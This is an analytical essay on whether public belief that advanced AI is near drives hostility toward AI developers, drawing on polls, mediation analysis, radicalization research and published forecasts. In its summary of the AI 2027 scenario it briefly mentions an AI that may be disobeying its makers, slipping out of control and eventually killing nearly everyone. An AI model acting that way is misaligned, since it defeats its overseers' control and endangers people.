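# How public belief about AI progress shapes hostility toward AI developers

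## What the question is and what would answer it

Public hostility toward AI developers is ill will toward the companies that build the most capable AI systems and toward their executives and researchers. It ranges from unfavorable poll answers to violence. People who think about the future of AI have long predicted that this hostility would grow as machines approached human ability. A testable version of that prediction, the *nearness hypothesis*, is that hostility toward developers rises as people come to believe that advanced AI (AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work) is close. The hypothesis is about what people believe, so it could be true even if those beliefs are wrong.

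Take two people who both dislike AI companies. Mara thinks that superhuman AI is two years away and that the companies are gambling with her life. Neil thinks AI is mostly hype, and that the data center outside town is raising his electricity bill. A pollster who asks them about AI companies gets the same answer twice, but only Mara fits the nearness hypothesis. If she came to believe that superhuman AI was fifty years off, her hostility ought to fall. Neil already believes something like that and is hostile anyway. (Neil doesn't refute the hypothesis. Perhaps he would be angrier still if he came round to Mara's view. His present hostility just has another cause.)

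Neil's complaint is common. A September 2026 poll found public concern about data centers' effect on electricity prices (Labow 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*). In the same poll, 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41 percent a year earlier (Ramakrishnan and Sanders 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI, new poll finds*). Seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data center in their own area (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). But these figures don't show how many people are like Neil, because a person can worry about both the power grid and superintelligence, or worry about the grid without being hostile to the companies. One Virginian whom Ramakrishnan and Sanders interviewed worried about the electricity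 data centers use, but also credited the centers with helping to keep the country competitive.

*Perceived nearness* is how soon a person believes advanced AI will arrive. Forecasters use the term AI timeline for an estimate of when a stated level of AI will arrive, and perceived nearness is an ordinary person's timeline, however vague. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey, which measures perceived nearness by asking Americans to guess "how many years from now" a given kind of AI will exist. The survey asks separately about artificial general intelligence, superintelligence, human-level AI and sentient AI. This matters because someone might expect human-level AI in five years and sentient AI never.

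Some poll questions sound relevant but don't measure belief about AI progress or hostility toward AI developers. In a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. This measures surprise, and a person who expected nothing from AI can be astonished by a chatbot and still think advanced AI is a century away. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports opinions of the technology, which people can dislike without being hostile to its developers, just as many people think alcohol is bad for society without resenting brewers.

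### The steps of hostility

Hostility ranges from an unfavorable opinion of developers, through a wish to slow their work, protest, harassment of particular people, and threats, to violence against people or property. Wanting to slow development or supporting regulation counts as hostility only when it comes with ill will, because someone can admire a company's researchers and still want a law that slows them.

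Research on older movements gives good reasons not to assume that a rise at the bottom of these steps implies a rise at the top. In the 1980s Klandermans and Oegema studied Dutch opposition to the deployment of cruise missiles. *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how individuals join movements, reports that 74 percent of their respondents opposed the missiles and 4 percent took part in a large protest against them. To take part, a sympathizer needed contact with the peace movement, a belief that attending would have some effect, acquaintances who were going, and no illness or work shift that prevented it.

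The same chapter describes how residents formed an organization after the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to stop the plant from restarting and to monitor the cleanup. Of the residents who agreed with those goals, 13 percent took part in its activities. Among the rest, the most common explanation was that they had never heard of the organization (26 percent), and only 4 percent denied that the problem was serious. So the number of protesters reflects organizing much more than how alarmed people are.

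The gap between opinion and action is wider for violence. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) reviews research on jihadist terrorism and concludes that opinion and action need separate models, which it presents as two pyramids. The opinion pyramid runs from people who don't care about a cause, through sympathizers and people who justify violence, to those who feel a personal moral duty to commit it. The action pyramid runs from people who do nothing, through legal activists and lawbreakers, to those who attack civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid. By the paper's account, 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act, while some people act without radical ideas, for revenge or status or because a friend is already involved.

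That 99 percent comes from a different cause and different populations, so it can't serve as an estimate for AI. The separation itself has held up, though. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) reports that studies measuring people's intentions find activism and radicalism to be separate dimensions, so willingness to march is not a weaker form of willingness to attack. If a poll shows dislike of AI companies rising by ten points, a forecast of arson would still need separate evidence.

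### The causal chain

For the nearness hypothesis to explain an act of hostility, an event such as a product release or a published result must first change perceived nearness. That change must then make people feel more threatened, they must blame developers for the threat, and some of them must act.

Any link between belief and hostility can fail, and the one from threat to blame is easy to overlook. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) found that 79 percent of the public worried that the government lacks a plan for the displacement of entire industries. Those people feel threatened by AI, but the worry they reported is about the government rather than AI developers.

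Leaving aside the last link, from ill will to action, a short formula describes the chain:

total effect = a × b + c

The total effect is how much an event changes hostility. The letter *a* stands for the change in perceived nearness that the event causes, *b* for the change in hostility that each unit of nearness brings, and *c* for whatever the event does to hostility by other routes. Statisticians call this kind of accounting mediation analysis. In the terms of *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a × b is the *indirect effect*, which runs through the variable in the middle, and *c* is the *direct effect*, which covers all other pathways. (Direct is an odd word for it, since Neil's route from data center to electricity bill to anger has steps of its own. And the usual notation differs: Agler and De Boeck (2017), in *On the Interpretation and Use of Mediation*, write c′ for the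 direct effect and keep plain c for the total.)

Only *b* tests the nearness hypothesis. It combines two effects, the extra threat people feel for each year nearer and the extra hostility toward developers for each unit of threat. If threatened people blame only the government, the second effect is zero, so *b* is too, unless nearness also increases hostility in some way that doesn't involve threat.

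Here is an example with invented numbers. A company releases a system that can do the work of an accounts department. Before the release, people expect advanced AI in 12 years on average, and afterwards in 9, so *a* is 3. Over the same month, hostility toward developers rises from 50 to 54 on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose people are angry about the layoffs that followed the release, and their beliefs about arrival dates don't affect their hostility. Then *b* is 0, *c* is 4, and the total is 3 × 0 + 4 = 4. The changes fit the nearness hypothesis even though expecting AI sooner did not make people more hostile.

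With *b* at 1 and *c* at 1, the total would again be 4, and nobody could use the before-and-after figures to tell the two situations apart. The total can also hide a real effect. Suppose *b* is 2, so that nearness does increase hostility, and *c* is −6, because people find the new system useful and like its maker more. The total is then zero. Agler and De Boeck warn that opposing effects of similar size can leave a total near zero even when both are large. Flat hostility during rapid AI progress would therefore not refute the hypothesis.

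The formula also assumes that every year matters equally, so moving from 40 years to 37 has the same effect as moving from 4 to 1, which is hard to believe. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) points out that the product a × b generally does not equal the causal effect when relationships are nonlinear.

The formula can also be wrong because *a* and *b* are averages over people who differ. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that an event makes half the population think advanced AI is four years nearer, but their hostility doesn't depend on how near they think it is. The other half would become one point more hostile for each year nearer, but the event doesn't change their timelines. Then *a* averages 2 and *b* averages 0.5, so the formula gives an indirect effect of 1 point. The true effect is zero, because the event changed the timelines only of people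 whose hostility doesn't depend on them.

This matters because researchers often test a mechanism by checking only whether an event moves the belief in the middle. Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024) proved in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* that such a check can neither establish nor rule out the mechanism without further assumptions. If we assume that the event can push everyone's belief in only one direction, then finding no movement rules the mechanism out. That is a strong assumption for AI, since the same product launch can persuade one viewer that advanced AI is close and another that it is a long way off. A finding that some famous AI result shortened people's timelines is useful, but it is evidence only about *a*, the event's effect on belief.

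### What each kind of evidence can establish

A correlation shows whether two things go together in the same people. For instance, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to relate their trust in AI companies, and the risks they see in AI, to their support for slowing AI down. A similar study of nearness and hostility would be useful for counting the Maras and the Neils, but it could not give us *b*. Beliefs and attitudes probably share causes such as worldview and personality, as Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) explain in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. Causation may also run backwards. A person who already distrusts technology companies might believe the worst about what they will build next, or might dismiss their forecasts as sales talk, and these reactions would push the correlation in opposite directions.

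Trends can show that opinion moved and when. In 2018 Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans how much they supported or opposed the development of AI, and found 41 percent in support and 22 percent opposed. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a project that put a similar question to Americans weekly from 2020 through 2022 and later moved to an automated daily survey, so comparable answers exist from before, during and after an incident. The question is about developing AI, so it captures hostility to developers only loosely. A shift in the trend reflects at best the total effect, with *b* and *c* combined, and it is also mixed with the effects of anything else that happened the same week. Daily data reduce the number of other plausible causes, since a slow rise in electricity prices, for example, would be a poor explanation for a jump in hostility the morning after a famous AI result.

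To measure *b*, researchers need to change perceived nearness without changing anything else. A *survey experiment* attempts this by giving randomly chosen groups different information and comparing their answers. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that random assignment makes differences between the groups reflect the information, plus some noise. If a text moves people's timelines two years nearer and raises hostility by three points, *b* is 1.5 points per year.

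That division is valid only if *c* is zero, and there is a good chance that it isn't. Dafoe and colleagues found that people who learn one thing revise their other beliefs to match. Subjects who read that a hypothetical country was "a democracy" also changed their guesses about which part of the world it was in. Similarly, someone who reads that advanced AI is two years off may conclude that layoffs are coming or that AI companies are about to become enormously powerful, and may resent the companies for that. Only some of these conclusions follow from AI being near. Dafoe and colleagues recommend checking for the unintended ones by asking both groups about something the text should not affect. An AI study could ask whether data centers have *already* raised local electricity bills, since no forecast can change that. Their attempts to prevent unintended conclusions had mixed results. Telling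 subjects to think about the scenario in the abstract did not work, and spelling out background details prevented changes only in beliefs about those details and ones closely tied to them.

Survey experiments can also miss an effect that exists. EGAP notes that a text may be too weak to change anyone's mind, or that subjects may have met the information before the survey, in which case both groups have in effect had the treatment. Many people in 2026 have already heard both that advanced AI is imminent and that it is hype. Survey results also don't necessarily carry over to real life. EGAP cites work by Boas and colleagues, who told voters about corruption in a survey experiment and a field experiment in the same setting and found very different effects on support for incumbents. And these experiments can only study milder forms of hostility, because researchers won't randomly assign people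 to be convinced that the end is near and then wait to see who makes threats.

Violence against AI developers may leave only single cases to study, such as the April 2026 attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A well-documented case can establish that believing advanced AI was near led to a sense of threat, then blame, then violence at least once, if the attacker's writings or testimony show those steps, but not how often this happens or that the belief set the attacker apart. McCauley and Moskalenko complain that most research on terrorists starts with known attackers and looks for what they have in common, and so picks up traits that many peaceful people share.

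Bartlett, Birdwell and King compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 nonviolent Muslim radicals from the same countries. Both groups distrusted the government and hated its foreign policy. The nonviolent radicals were more likely to have jobs, to have been to university and to have taken part in political protest. A researcher who had studied only the 58 terrorists might easily have concluded that distrust of government made them violent. A study of attacks on AI companies would also need a comparison group of people who are just as sure as the attackers that advanced AI is near but have not attacked anyone.

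## The prediction that hostility rises as machines approach human ability

An early and detailed version of the nearness hypothesis came from Hugo de Garis, who directed a project at Xiamen University in China to build an artificial brain. In 2008 he published *The Artilect War*, a conference paper with the same title and theme as his longer 2005 book. An *artilect*, short for artificial intellect, is a machine with godlike intelligence, trillions of trillions of times above the human level. De Garis predicts that people will split over whether to build artilects while machines are still catching up with humans, and that the split will end in war.

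### From household robots to assassination

The predicted conflict begins as household robots get smarter every year and people ask whether robots will match or surpass them, and whether anyone can stop it. The debate spreads from specialists to the general public. As the gap in intelligence narrows, people form political parties around the issue. *Cosmists* want to build artilects, *Terrans* want to prevent them, and *Cyborgs* want to become artilects by adding parts to their own brains. The debate grows more hostile, and once increasingly intelligent machines are everywhere, alarm turns to panic. People start to assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and to burn and sabotage robot factories. The Terrans then try to seize power and kill the Cosmists, who have anticipated the attack, and the war kills billions of people late in this century.

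The first step of this prediction is plausible, since some people who own machines that improve every year would probably ask where the improvement was heading. The later steps need extra assumptions, including that ordinary people can see the gap between machine and human ability closing. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that the general public was among the groups that had underestimated it most. Progress in mathematics or hacking is much easier to miss than a robot that loads the dishwasher one year and cooks dinner the next.

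Political parties formed around this question need voters who care about it more than they care about taxes or immigration. De Garis expects voters to care that much because the survival of the species is at stake. But people often care less about an enormous loss that might happen than about a small one that arrives every month, such as an electricity bill.

The research on radicalization in the previous section gives little reason to expect violence to grow in step with public alarm. One person can carry out an assassination whether or not there is a panic. The 2026 attacks on AI companies and their staff fit the prediction that there would be violence, but they happened before people had homes full of intelligent robots, so they don't confirm that violence would arise in the way predicted.

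De Garis also gives a reason for hostility to rise that doesn't depend on panic. The Terrans think artilects might exterminate humanity, and they know that nobody could fight an artilect once it existed. So they have to strike while their opponents are still human engineers. This deadline gives them more reason to attack as artilects get closer.

Suppose two Terrans both think there is a one in five chance that artilects would kill everyone. One expects artilects in forty years, so she has time to campaign, vote, and see whether engineers can make the machines safe. The other expects them in two years and may have only one election left before then. They are equally afraid of artilects, but the second has much more reason to act now. So *b* from the previous section (the extra hostility for each unit of nearness) could be positive even if nearness didn't make anyone feel more threatened.

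Someone facing a deadline could lobby for an emergency law, though, instead of turning to violence. De Garis predicts killing because he assumes Terrans would accept a few million dead Cosmists to save billions of people. That trade only makes sense if killing Cosmists would stop the machines, and de Garis gives reasons to think it wouldn't. He expects enormous economic momentum behind the machines and even greater military momentum, since neither the US nor China can let the other get ahead. He also expects assassinations to strengthen the Cosmists' resolve. A Terran who believed all this should expect an attack to anger the builders without stopping the machines.

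Expecting AI to reach human ability soon can also make people give up. Dutch opponents of cruise missiles were unlikely to join a protest unless they thought it would have some effect, and someone who thinks superhuman AI is both two years away and unstoppable may see no point in acting. The first-strike argument depends on the assumption that a shorter timeline produces more urgency than resignation, but that is an empirical question.

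De Garis (2001) gave an earlier, simpler version of the argument in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, with Cosmists, Terrans and a war, but no political parties or burning factories in between. He also predicted that the "artilect debate" would be on everyone's mind within a few years. Seven years later, he wrote that it was still largely confined to technical people. He was wrong about the timing, but that doesn't refute the claim that hostility rises as machines approach human ability. That claim would be in doubt if the public came to see machines as almost its equals and stayed as friendly to their makers as before. If most people who attacked AI companies turned out to think that AI was hype, de Garis would have correctly predicted the attacks but not the motive.

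De Garis's own evidence about public opinion comes from his talks, which he usually ended by asking the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they would wipe humanity out. The votes ranged between 60/40 and 40/60, and he concluded that such an even split would make the war more bitter.

These votes are weak evidence that hostility rises as machines improve. People who attend a talk about godlike machines don't represent the public, and these people had just listened to de Garis before he asked them to vote. His question was also about artilects rather than the people building them. Without a series of dated results, nobody can tell whether opposition grew as machines improved. De Garis also noticed that most people were, like him, highly ambivalent, so an even split could reflect each person's mixed feelings rather than two camps ready to kill each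 other.

### Moral stigma

In 2023 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller predicted a backlash without a war, in which people would come to see AI research as evil and shun those who do it. He thinks violence by activists almost always backfires because it costs them their moral superiority. People stigmatize things that hurt them, and Miller thought AI would hurt them by taking their jobs and sense of purpose, leaving them feeling betrayed, helping criminals and terrorists to kill, and producing sexual chatbots with the voices of people's neighbors and ex-lovers. He expected some people to fear extinction too. Miller emphasized laid-off lawyers, accountants and programmers, who are educated and politically engaged and would suddenly have time to organize. He guessed that unemployment would provoke a backlash within 5 to 20 years.

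The stigma would then slow AI by driving away the people the field depends on. Researchers would leave for cybersecurity or video games, where they could earn good money without their families' disapproval. Investors would sell, because a stigmatized AI lab would also hurt the reputation of the large company that owned it. Suppliers, banks and landlords would stop doing business with AI companies. Legislators would find it easier to ban something that voters already thought was immoral.

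Most of this argument doesn't depend on perceived nearness. Miller says job losses will grow as human-level AI gets closer, but a paralegal who loses her job to software can resent the company that made it without any opinion about what the company will build next. Her anger belongs in *c*, the part of the effect that doesn't depend on beliefs about arrival dates. Fear of extinction and fear of future layoffs do depend on what people expect. So hostility could rise alongside AI capability as Miller predicted even if the nearness hypothesis is false.

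The weakest step in Miller's argument is from stigma to slowdown. Miller points out that researchers in behavior genetics and the study of intelligence have faced stigma for decades and have become less sensitive to it. He thinks AI researchers are more vulnerable because they are used to prestige. They may be, but those who care most about other people's opinions would leave first, and those who stayed might work as fast as before. Miller's prediction would fail if most people came to regard AI research as shameful but companies could still hire and raise money freely.

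Miller also ran some informal Twitter polls. Of the 1,106 people who gave a likelihood, about 69 percent put the chance of a strong anti-AI backlash in the next 20 years above 20 percent. In another poll, with 731 votes, attitudes toward AI researchers were slightly positive overall. Only about 1 percent of his followers voted in the backlash poll, so it has the same main defect as de Garis's show of hands. Still, the two results suggest that people can expect a backlash without feeling hostile themselves.

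### Attitudes toward machines that don't exist yet

Seth Herd, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI* that current polls are a poor guide to how people will react to AGI (artificial general intelligence, here meaning human-level AI with goals of its own). He says people are bad at imagining hypothetical situations, and when they answer questions about AI they mostly think of the systems they know. When Herd wrote, those systems did what users asked and then stopped, and had no lasting goals. Herd thinks many people would quickly become alarmed if they met a machine that had goals and kept pursuing them.

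Herd's precedent is COVID, when public attitudes changed within weeks because evidence arrived and a few very worried people forcefully told everyone else to worry too. He expects something similar if AI becomes recognizably humanlike before it becomes clever enough to be dangerous. De Garis expects alarm to grow a little with each year's robots, whereas Herd thinks it could stay low for years and then jump.

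The comparison with COVID is only partly convincing. People could count the sick and the dead, and nobody found the virus useful, whereas human-level AI would probably arrive as a product with many satisfied customers.

There is also a tension in the argument. Herd suggests that people outside the field already picture the AI of science fiction, with goals and a will of its own, and are alarmed to hear that engineers are building it. If so, their present attitudes are some evidence of how they'd feel about the real thing. Herd answers that evidence of real AGI would change how urgent the problem seemed to these people, rather than what they believed. That is close to the nearness hypothesis, since it involves a change in their sense of how soon AGI is coming.

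But Herd hopes the public will react by demanding that the government take control of AGI projects, and people could make that demand without ill will toward the companies.

The argument can also become a way to dismiss any inconvenient poll, because someone can always say that the public hasn't seen *real* AGI yet. To be testable it needs a stated threshold. Herd names agency, goals and persistence, and the AI agents of 2026, which can carry out long tasks unattended, have at least some of the first. If agents that people recognize as having all three come into everyday use and public alarm doesn't move, he is wrong. (He concedes in a footnote that present attitudes are some evidence about future ones, just not much.)

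### A forecast with dates and numbers

De Garis, Miller and Herd leave the timing and size of the backlash vague. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is much more specific. It describes, in steps of a few months or less, how a fictional company called OpenBrain builds superhuman AI. In the slowdown ending, the company pauses to make its systems safe, while in the race ending it doesn't, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. The scenario includes these forecasts about public opinion and protest:

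| Date in the scenario | Public opinion and protest |
|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 10,000 people join an anti-AI protest in Washington, at a time when many fear that the next wave of AI will take their jobs |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain announces AGI; 25 percent approve of the company and 60 percent disapprove, a net rating of −35 |
| August 2027 | The net rating is falling toward −40 |
| October 2027 | A leak reveals that OpenBrain's secret AI may be out of control; a "massive backlash" follows, and 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem |
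| March 2028 (slowdown ending) | The net rating is around −20, and the public mostly wants AI to stop |
| Mid-2028 (race ending) | The economy is booming, and people are "happy to be replaced" |

Only the late-2026 forecast is due on the original schedule. Capabilities have also lagged somewhat behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put progress on their quantitative measures at about 65 percent of the forecast pace, and later raised that to about 75 percent as of July 2026. At 75 percent, the approval rating forecast for July 2027, 27 months after publication, would be due after 36 months, in April 2028. The Washington protest would move to the middle of 2027. These dates may be too late. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an *MIT Technology Review* analysis, reports that Kokotajlo now says core capabilities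 are ahead of schedule. Adjusting the dates makes sense only if hostility depends on what AI can do. If it depends on electricity prices or elections, the original dates are the right ones to check.

The general direction looks right so far. ABC News found in 2026 that most Americans say AI is bad for society, and protesters have marched on AI companies. But their reasons are more varied than the fear of unemployment in the scenario. At a protest in early 2026 over OpenAI's work with the military, one man told a reporter that he hated billionaires and their unaccountable power, and that he increasingly feared humanoid robots (Platformer, *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*). In July 2026, the novelist Robin Sloan joined a march from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's. He explains in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he would have stayed away from a march with the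 diffuse message that AI is bad. He went because the organizers had one precise demand, that the head of every major lab commit to pausing if all the other major labs credibly did the same.

According to Newsroom America, the *MIT Technology Review* analysis found the scenario weaker in its account of how AI would affect society than in its key numbers. That is a reason to treat the approval ratings as educated guesses.

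The scenario also supports the nearness hypothesis less than one might expect, given that it was written by people who think superintelligence may be close. In May 2027 most of the public still underestimates how fast AI is moving, and in July it regards AI as a Big Tech plot to steal jobs. So OpenBrain is already very unpopular with people who mostly don't expect what is coming. The October leak reveals that far more advanced AI exists, but the same newspaper article also reports that the AI can help make bioweapons, can automate most office jobs and may be disobeying its makers, so even someone inside the scenario couldn't tell which of these revelations people were angry about.

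After that, hostility falls even as advanced AI gets nearer. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's net rating recovers from about −40 to about −20 by March 2028, one month before superintelligence arrives, possibly because people like the company better once it has slowed down and the government is supervising it. In the race ending, opposition fades away as AI overtakes people at everything. If Kokotajlo and colleagues are right about either ending, hostility depends at least as much on how developers behave and how the economy is doing as on how near advanced AI is.

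The two endings also bear on Miller's claim that a backlash would slow the field. Both follow the same public outrage. In one, a committee overseeing OpenBrain votes 6–4 to slow down, partly because of public pressure. In the other the vote goes 6–4 the other way, and the United States and China race on "over public objections", in the words of Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In the real world, investors haven't fled. Newsroom America reports that the scenario was largely correct about the leading labs' revenue and annual spending on data centers, both of which it had growing very quickly. Either the public's dislike of AI isn't yet the moral disgust that Miller had in mind, or that disgust has less power over investors than he thought. (He was writing about the period up to 2043, so there is plenty of time left.)

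### Familiarity and usefulness

The main objection to all these predictions is that people may get used to AI and come to like it. De Garis partly accepted this in 2001, when he wrote that for the next 30 years or so artificial brains would be "far too useful to be suppressed", since they would clean houses, teach children, advise experts and make the planet richer. On that timeline, people would still be grateful for AI in 2026 and would become terrified later. But by then they would depend on the machines more than ever, and their panic would have to be strong enough to overcome that dependence.

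Familiarity can stop alarm from building up. Kokotajlo and colleagues note in a footnote that things that sound like science fiction keep coming true, while the range of ideas people take seriously shifts just fast enough to stay ahead of what exists. If each year's robots seem normal by the time the next year's arrive, the steady improvement that de Garis expected to frighten people would calm them instead. This objection applies less to Herd's sudden jump in alarm, because people would have had no time to adjust.

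People who find AI useful can be alarmed by its progress without becoming hostile to its developers. Someone may be frightened because she believes superhuman AI is close, and still feel warmly toward the company whose software diagnosed her daughter. A commenter on Herd's essay suggested that the backlash might be weak if AI made some goods much cheaper, reasoning that voters forgive unemployment more readily than rising prices, but didn't think this was likely.

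One problem with the objection is that AI's usefulness also makes it threatening. A system that can do the accounts can replace the accountant, who will be no less angry because her employer finds it useful. People can also like a product and resent the company that makes it, as many do with their phones. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine this in a scenario for July 2027, when one in ten Americans considers an AI a close friend and 60 percent disapprove of OpenBrain.

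Researchers could test whether people accept AI more when they find it useful by giving a random half of a group free access to an AI system for several months, then comparing how the two halves feel about AI developers and how soon they expect advanced AI. If the half with access expected advanced AI sooner and liked the developers more, the system's usefulness would have outweighed any hostility caused by believing advanced AI is near, at least among people who hadn't lost their jobs to AI.

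## How near people think advanced AI is

De Garis and Herd both expect alarm to grow once the public can see human-level machines coming. In spring 2026, most people did not expect even a much narrower milestone soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts, collected between April 20 and May 11, of when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The public's median forecast was 2037, compared with 2030 for AI experts and 2028 for superforecasters (people with exceptional records of predicting world events).

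An AI that met this standard could still be useless at running a school or arguing a court case, so it wouldn't necessarily be advanced AI. But the question has a measurable answer, which is rare for questions about AI timelines.

The same survey asked how long a task AI would be able to complete by the end of 2026, again at 80 percent success. The best model managed 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The public's median guess was 3 hours, close to the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5. So the public expected the figure to double in eight months, and then to take about ten years to go from 3 hours to 8. Hardly anyone would deliberately forecast such a slowdown. Perhaps people had a recent number to start from when answering one question but not the other.

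### What METR has measured

The eight-hour standard refers to a benchmark from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR hires skilled professionals to do programming, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, records how long they take, and gives AI agents the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the staff then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. The curve has this form:

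chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR calls *h* the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time. (Neither is the time the AI spends working. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.)

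An AI model's time horizons at 50 percent and 80 percent success can be far apart. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, gave METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, meaning they succeeded on half of tasks that long, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The forecasting question was about 80% success on eight-hour tasks. If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5 (*k* of about 0.8), a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds on about 73% of eight-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is about five hours. At METR's doubling rate, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027.

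That estimate is rough, since newer models may have a different *k*. METR's horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is only about four months of progress at the current rate. Progress would have to nearly stop for the public's median date to be right.

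Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The recent growth in 50% horizons has come in the harder range, so it isn't an artifact of easy tasks, either.

There is better evidence for doubting AI's abilities in ordinary work. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic check, and the people who set the human times knew about as much about each project as a new hire would. METR itself warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside the companies, and his figures imply 80% horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI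 and 9 at Google. When the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own office, none met its standard for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). So someone who answers 2037 is probably badly wrong about METR's benchmark, but may be less wrong about the office work she has in mind.

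### Who underestimated progress

In Todd's scoring of forecasts, superforecasters underestimated AI progress as badly as the public did, and AI experts underestimated it less. Most forecasters expected the 80% horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

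Todd also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

Some forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, which was almost exactly right. The median was also about right on a test of machine learning research and fairly close on two other tests, but it was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

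It is also possible to overcorrect. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March the best model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts much too conservative. But METR's figure for public models in November was 27 hours, so her January guess may have been about right. (METR had added longer tasks by then, so the comparison isn't exact.)

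Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. That helps explain how the public could miss so much progress, since people who follow the job market but not mathematics research have seen little change.

### How the answer depends on the question

In other surveys the public has seemed to expect advanced AI much sooner, or not at all. From May to July 2023, the Sentience Institute, a research organization, asked 1,099 American adults about several kinds of AI in the AIMS survey described earlier, without defining them. For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza surveyed 1,026 adults in Sweden between June and October 2024. They asked whether AI would lead to a given development, and asked only those who said yes when it would happen.

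| Milestone | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI), undefined | US adults, 2023 | Median of 2 years away |
| Human-level AI, undefined | US adults, 2023 | Median of 5 years away |
| Superintelligence, undefined | US adults, 2023 | Median of 5 years away |
| Computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans | Swedish adults, 2024 | 13% within ten years, 72% never |
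| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | Swedish adults, 2024 | 10% within ten years, 66% never |
| 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | General public, 2026 | Median of 2037 |

In the superintelligence rows, the American median was five years, so about half the guesses were for five years or less. In Sweden, 3 percent of people expected uncontrollable superintelligence within five years. The share of people who hold Mara's belief that superhuman AI is very near is therefore about half or about 3 percent, depending on which survey one believes.

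Some of that difference may be real, since the surveys were a year apart and in different countries. But the questions were also very different. A Swede who expected superintelligence to stay under control had to answer that uncontrollable superintelligence wouldn't happen. Asking how many years away something is also suggests that it is coming, whereas the Swedish researchers first let people say it would never come.

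Definitions affect experts' answers too. In a 2023 survey cited by Fors Connolly and colleagues, 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about every occupation becoming fully automatable, the 50 percent date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Perhaps "every occupation" makes people think of priests and nurses, whom they don't expect machines to replace, while "every task" sounds like a technical specification.

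The same thing may have happened in Sweden, where more people expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34 percent) than expected AI to do all jobs as well as humans (28 percent), even though an AI intelligent enough to escape human control could presumably learn to do those jobs.

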